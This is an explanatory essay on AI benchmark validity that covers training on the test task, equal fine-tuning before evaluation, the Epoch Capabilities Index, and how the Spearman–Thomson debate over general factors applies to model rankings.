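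They also want every test task to differ enough from everything in the model's training data, but they don't say how to measure the difference. Comparing texts would miss shared methods, as it did in the experiment by Goudarzi and colleagues.

The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, doubts that a supply of new tasks is enough. Developers no longer need the test items, or even examples of them, because they can produce suitable training data from a description of the kind of task. On this view, developers can train for any test with a stable format, even one with new questions every month, but not for one that keeps changing in unpredictable ways.

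The history of ARC-AGI-3 fits this view but does not prove it. Developers could study the format from July 2025, when ARC Prize released a preview with a few playable games. At the full launch in March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent, but by September GPT-6 had reached 99.9 percent with the adapted setup. In those 14 months, developers could have trained models on a great many imitation games. Models also improved at many other things during that time, and ARC Prize can't inspect their training data to tell how much of the gain came from each.

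Testing models before developers know the format would avoid that uncertainty, but the scores could be too low if the setup doesn't suit the model. The models of March 2026, for example, had to play with a setup that discarded much of their reasoning, which may have caused some of their failures. A fairer first test would let each developer adjust the model's memory settings on unrelated tasks before revealing the games.

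## Equal practice for every model, and the general factor that remains

Evaluators can rarely find out how much a developer has practised for a test, but they can give every model the same practice just before it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proposed this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* because they thought forbidding such preparation was futile. They compared the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and other athletes took it up.

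### Practising the task without seeing the test

Training on the test task means using knowledge about a test while training a model. For example, the benchmark MMLU asks about many school and university subjects and offers four answers, marked A to D. A developer who knows this can add thousands of other four-choice questions to the training corpus, or try several mixtures of training data and keep the one that gives the best MMLU score. Neither method trains the model on MMLU questions, so neither is contamination. In Thorndike's terms, the model learns the way of answering, an element that all the test items share, without learning the content of any of them.

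Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which had not yet had the fine-tuning that makes a chatbot. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. To compare models fairly, they estimated the computing power behind each one as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Llama 3 8B, with about 15 trillion tokens, comes to roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, and the much larger but older Llama 2 70B, with 2 trillion tokens, to 8 × 10²³. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

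accuracy = chance level + gain from computing power + lead of newer models

Newer models outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computing power by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved greatly, while newer ones improved only a little. The remaining lead was small and not statistically significant.

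The practice also changed the models' ranking. On GSM8K, models moved 7.7 places on average, and one moved 21. Pythia, an older family that had scored no better than chance, now fitted the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

As a check, the researchers recreated the lead by giving copies of the older models some practice. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than the newer models had, and further practice for both groups removed the copies' lead.

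### Was the lead real?

A model's earlier lead can be real even if other models match its score after practice. If one pupil has studied fractions for a year and another has not, and both score the same after an intensive course, the first pupil's lead was still real, even though the second caught up quickly. Similarly, practice on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model much arithmetic as well as the form of the test. Newer models may therefore have been better at arithmetic before the practice, despite the GSM8K result. That result shows that task-specific practice can produce the advantage, but it does not show whether the practice teaches a format or a skill.

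The evidence for MMLU is better because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could change the format and keep the questions. For an invented question such as "Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar?", MMLU's usual format lists four options and the model answers with a letter. In a cloze test, the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to "carbon dioxide", "oxygen" and so on as continuations of the question. Newer models led on MMLU when answering with letters but had no significant lead in the cloze format.

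On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, newer models had no significant lead over older ones in the usual cloze format. When the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style, a lead appeared that was about as large as on MMLU. Fine-tuning the models on the MMLU practice questions removed it. Better science knowledge or common sense would have helped in both formats, so most of the lead probably came from skill at multiple-choice questions.

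The same skill affects claims about emergence, in which models score at chance up to some size and then improve abruptly. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² operations. After those models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, their scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. Some of the smaller models apparently contained enough information to beat chance but could not yet use it to choose the right letter.

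### Twenty-four rankings become more alike

If models are unequally prepared for each benchmark, their rankings will differ from one benchmark to another, even when the benchmarks measure related skills. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether equal practice reduces this disagreement. They used 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks on subjects such as grammar, science, medicine and mathematics. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a separate copy of every model on the same training examples, which produced 1,464 copies.

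They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

With 61 models there are 1,830 pairs. If two benchmarks put 1,391 pairs in the same order and 439 in opposite orders, tau is (1,391 − 439)/1,830, or 0.52, which was the average before practice. After practice the average was 0.76, which corresponds to about 220 pairs in opposite orders.

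| Measure | Tested directly | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two benchmarks (tau) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Agreement of NQ-Open (short factual questions) with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variation on the first dimension, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variation on the second dimension, all models | 13% | 7% |
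| Variation on the first dimension, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks and became almost as high between subjects as within them. For example, agreement was 0.83 among question-answering benchmarks and 0.81 between those and medical benchmarks.

The last three rows of the table come from principal component analysis, which finds one number per model and one weight per benchmark that, multiplied together, reproduce as much of the variation in the scores as possible. If every benchmark ranked the models in the same order and with the same relative gaps, one number per model would reproduce all of the variation. Zhang and colleagues describe the table after practice as "essentially rank one", meaning it essentially has one dimension. This is close to true for the Qwen models, but for all the models together, the second dimension still accounts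 for 7 percent of the variation.

The agreement seems to reflect differences between the models that existed before the practice. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models, before any practice, by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after all the models were released. For base models, this ranking agreed at 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after practice. For models already fine-tuned to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51, probably because that fine-tuning improves benchmark scores but makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

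The single dimension may partly reflect the choice of models and benchmarks. The largest model has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the first dimension rises with the computing power used in training. Larger models are better at almost everything, so even unrelated tests will tend to rank such a varied group similarly. The benchmarks also resemble each other more than their subjects suggest, because most are multiple-choice tests. Zhang and colleagues excluded six other benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as practice that failed to help more than a fifth of the models. These choices do not explain the rise in agreement, since both comparisons used the same models and benchmarks, but they may explain part of its final level.

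Equal practice measures what a model can achieve after preparation, which matters most to someone who plans to adapt it. The direct scores are more useful to someone who wants a chatbot that works today. Some companies also make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, so evaluators can't apply the method to every leading model.

### Practice without a training set

Many benchmarks have no suitable training material, and the choice of substitute can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 solved problems from each of several collections. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection.

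Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model first practises on that example by reinforcement learning. It then attempts each test question many times without seeing the answer, and the training program rewards the model's most common answer. If a model answers a problem correctly in 6 of 10 attempts, the most common answer is correct, so the training can raise its success rate from 60 percent towards 100. If it is right in only 3 attempts and gives the same wrong answer in 5, the training rewards the mistake. The method therefore mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already sometimes do, much as Gick and Holyoak's hint helped only students who remembered a useful story.

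Practising on the test questions, even without the answers, could make the scores misleading. Wang and Heckel checked this by letting models practise on half of MATH500 and testing them on the other half. The two scores were almost identical.

They then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further in mathematical reasoning. In published results, these versions led the original by an average of 27 points. After every model had practised in the new way, the lead almost disappeared, and the original did better than several of them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned by imitating a much stronger model, kept an advantage on every test. Presumably it had learned something that the original could not find by choosing among its own answers.

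Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. As with GSM8K, that may be too strong, because answering correctly nine times in ten instead of six is a real improvement even if the model already knew the method. In addition, the 27-point lead comes from earlier papers, while the scores after practice come from Wang and Heckel's own tests, so differences in prompts or scoring may explain part of the change.

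Equal practice might also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarks as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, which means some developer can always gain by changing only its own strategy. Under mild conditions, fine-tuning all models before the test produces exactly one equilibrium, which ranks them by their latent quality. But the theorem assumes that there is a single latent quality to rank, so it can't be used to show that one exists.

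### One number for each model

A table of scores with nearly one dimension has what psychologists call a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among the tests. The British psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea in 1904, after finding that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that every test measures a general ability, which he later called g, and something specific to that test.

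The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to AI models. The *Overview* from the research group Epoch AI describes it as a single scale of general capability built from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI needs such a scale because no benchmark stays useful for long. Early models score near zero on hard benchmarks and later models score near 100 on easy ones, but Epoch AI can link the two kinds through models that have scores on both.

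Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. One of the ARC-AGI benchmarks has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty, and 0.21 × 4.6 is about 0.97, so its expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.97)), or roughly 72 percent. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model's expected score is about 59 percent.

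A program estimates all these numbers together from the published scores. Epoch AI then sets the scale by arbitrarily assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to qualify.

Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest value on the index, 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the lead. Epoch AI explains that new results can change the estimate for a model even when its own scores have stayed the same.

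The leading models' capabilities are far above the difficulty of the older benchmarks. By the formula above, models with capabilities of 164 and 166 would have expected ARC-AGI scores of 98.0 and 98.7 percent, which are too close to tell the models apart reliably.

A single overall score also hides differences between subjects. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall than Claude Fable 5.1 but lower in software engineering, with 164 against 167. Astra's score in mathematics was 170. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. This result is consistent with the index, which compares models with each other and not with the requirements of a job. But it shows that a high score is weak evidence that a model can do a particular job.

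The general factor depends on who takes the tests as well as on which tests they take. Most people find grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have had the opposite pattern. No single score can therefore rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

Epoch AI says that its index, like an IQ test, is meant to capture a broad underlying capability. The index can't confirm that such a capability exists, because its formula gives each model a single capability number whatever the scores are. If a model had ten unrelated abilities, the formula would still produce one number, though that number would fit the scores less well. Even a good fit has more than one possible explanation, as Spearman's critics pointed out.

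### A general factor without a general ability

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) traces today's debate about general intelligence to the controversy between Spearman and the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson. In 1916 Thomson used test scores he generated by throwing dice to show that Spearman's pattern of correlations can appear even when nobody has a general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small elements and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests would then correlate because their samples overlap.

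Suppose there are N elements. People differ in each one by the same amount (a variance of 1), and being strong in one element makes nobody more likely to be strong in another. A test score is the sum of the elements that the test draws on. If one test draws on a share p₁ of the elements and another on a share p₂, then:

variance of the first score = Np₁, and variance of the second = Np₂

covariance of the scores = number of shared elements = Np₁p₂

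correlation = Np₁p₂ ÷ √(Np₁ × Np₂) = √(p₁p₂)

The second line holds because the elements are independent, so only those in both tests make the two scores vary together. Each test's elements are a random sample, so the second test includes a share p₂ of the first test's Np₁ elements.

With 100 elements, two tests that each draw on 50 share 25 on average. Their correlation is 25 ÷ √(50 × 50) = 0.5, which is the same as √(0.5 × 0.5). If one test draws on 90 elements and the other on 40, they share 36 on average, and the correlation is 36 ÷ √(90 × 40) = 36/60 = 0.6. The overlap in any one pair may be a little larger or smaller by chance, but with thousands of elements this hardly matters.

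The next table gives the correlations among four such tests, with each test's share of the elements in brackets.

| | B (0.64) | C (0.49) | D (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.81) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| B (0.64) | | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| C (0.49) | | | 0.35 |

In Spearman's theory, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the general ability, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 reproduce this table exactly. For A and B, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. But these loadings are the square roots of the four shares. A statistician who saw only the correlations could not tell whether they came from one ability or from thousands of independent elements.

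We could still call the total of a person's elements their general ability. People differ in that total, and it predicts how they will do on a new test. But the total is a sum of the elements and does not cause them, just as a household's total spending does not cause it to buy bread.

### Thorndike's side of the dispute

Thorndike agreed with Thomson, and had opposed Spearman before Thomson did. In 1909 he and two colleagues reported that intelligence correlated much less with the ability to judge lengths and weights than Spearman's theory implied, and they rejected the idea of one factor common to all mental work. In the 1920s he suggested that a more intelligent person has more mental connections, of the same kind as everyone else's, which is close to treating general ability as a total. He accepted totals when they were useful, and his own intelligence test combined four kinds of task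 into one score.

This position follows from the theory of identical elements, since shared elements would explain both why two tests correlate and why practice on one helps with the other. In Thomson's model, however, correlation is symmetric and transfer need not be. Suppose one test has 90 elements, another has 40, and they share 36. If practice improves all of a test's elements equally, practice on the larger test improves 36 of the 40 elements in the smaller one, or 0.9 of what direct practice would. Practice on the smaller test improves 36 of the 90 elements in the larger one, or 0.4. The correlation is 0.6 either way, but transfer from the larger test to the smaller is more than twice as large as the reverse. Researchers have found similarly unequal transfer with puzzles and memory tasks.

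Even this calculation assumes that practice can change every element. If the two tests correlate because of elements that training doesn't change, practice on one will not help with the other. This may be why n-back training improved reasoning so little.

### Applying Thomson's model to AI scores

By a rough calculation, Thomson's model can account for the size of the general factor that Zhang and colleagues found. If 24 tests all draw on the same share p of the elements, every pair has a correlation of p, and the first dimension accounts for (1 + 23p)/24 of the variation in standardised scores. A figure of 86 percent requires p = 0.85, and the 70 percent before practice requires p = 0.69. The model fits the rest of the table less well. It predicts that the second dimension accounts for about 1 percent of the variation or less, but Zhang and colleagues found 13 and 7 percent. Spearman's theory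 has the same problem. Whatever explains the general factor, some benchmarks evidently have more in common with each other than with the rest.

In Thomson's model, an element produces differences in score only if some AI models have it and others lack it. Equal practice can remove such differences, so once every model has learned to answer with a letter, that habit stops affecting the ranking. The general factor that remains consists of whatever practice on a few thousand examples could not equalise, and it may combine several things, such as wide knowledge and skill with language.

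The assumption that elements are independent is doubtful for language models, though. A model with more parameters and more training text is likely to have more of every element, so differences in computing power could produce a general factor even among tests that share no elements. Similarly, pupils who have spent more years at school tend to be better at both French and chemistry, but this doesn't mean that French helps with chemistry or that both depend on a single talent.

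Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators need not assume a hidden ability. They define a model's generality as its average performance over a wide range of tasks. This definition avoids Spearman's assumption because it makes no claim about causes, but the average depends on which tasks the evaluators include and how they weight them. If mathematics and medicine count equally, a model that scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in medicine ties with one that scores 70 in both, but it falls behind if the evaluators give medicine more questions.

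If one of two models is better on one of the 24 benchmarks after equal practice, a buyer can expect it to be better on another about 88 percent of the time. That prediction is enough for many purposes, and it is equally useful under Thomson's theory and Spearman's. It applies to benchmarks of the same sort and models from a similar range, and is less reliable for tasks that require something the benchmarks don't test.

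### What could separate the explanations

A correlation can't show whether one ability or a broad overlap of elements produced it, so researchers have to run experiments or examine the models' training data. An experiment that trains a model broadly may not distinguish the two explanations. If a developer trains a model on the whole range of tasks in one benchmark and this improves the general ability, Spearman's theory predicts that scores on other tests will rise in proportion to their loadings on the general factor. Thomson's model predicts the same proportions, because a test with a higher loading draws on more of the improved elements.

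A narrower change is more informative. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed one known element, replacing answer letters with cloze questions on the same subject matter, and the lead of newer models disappeared. Goudarzi and colleagues varied the method and the topic of mathematics problems separately. Huan and colleagues found that training a model on mathematics lowered its scores on some other tests. One general ability could not by itself explain this, since an increase in it should have raised scores on all of them.

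Researchers can also search a public training corpus, such as Olmo 3's, for exercises that resemble items in two benchmarks. Removing those exercises and retraining the model would test whether they caused scores on the two benchmarks to rise together.

Zhang and colleagues tested each of the 1,464 fine-tuned copies only on the benchmark it had practised. Testing every copy on the other 23 benchmarks would take 33,672 more evaluations but no new training, and would measure how much practice on each benchmark improves performance on each of the others. If researchers first listed the formats, subjects and methods that each pair of benchmarks shares, they could check whether those lists predict the transfer better than the correlations do.
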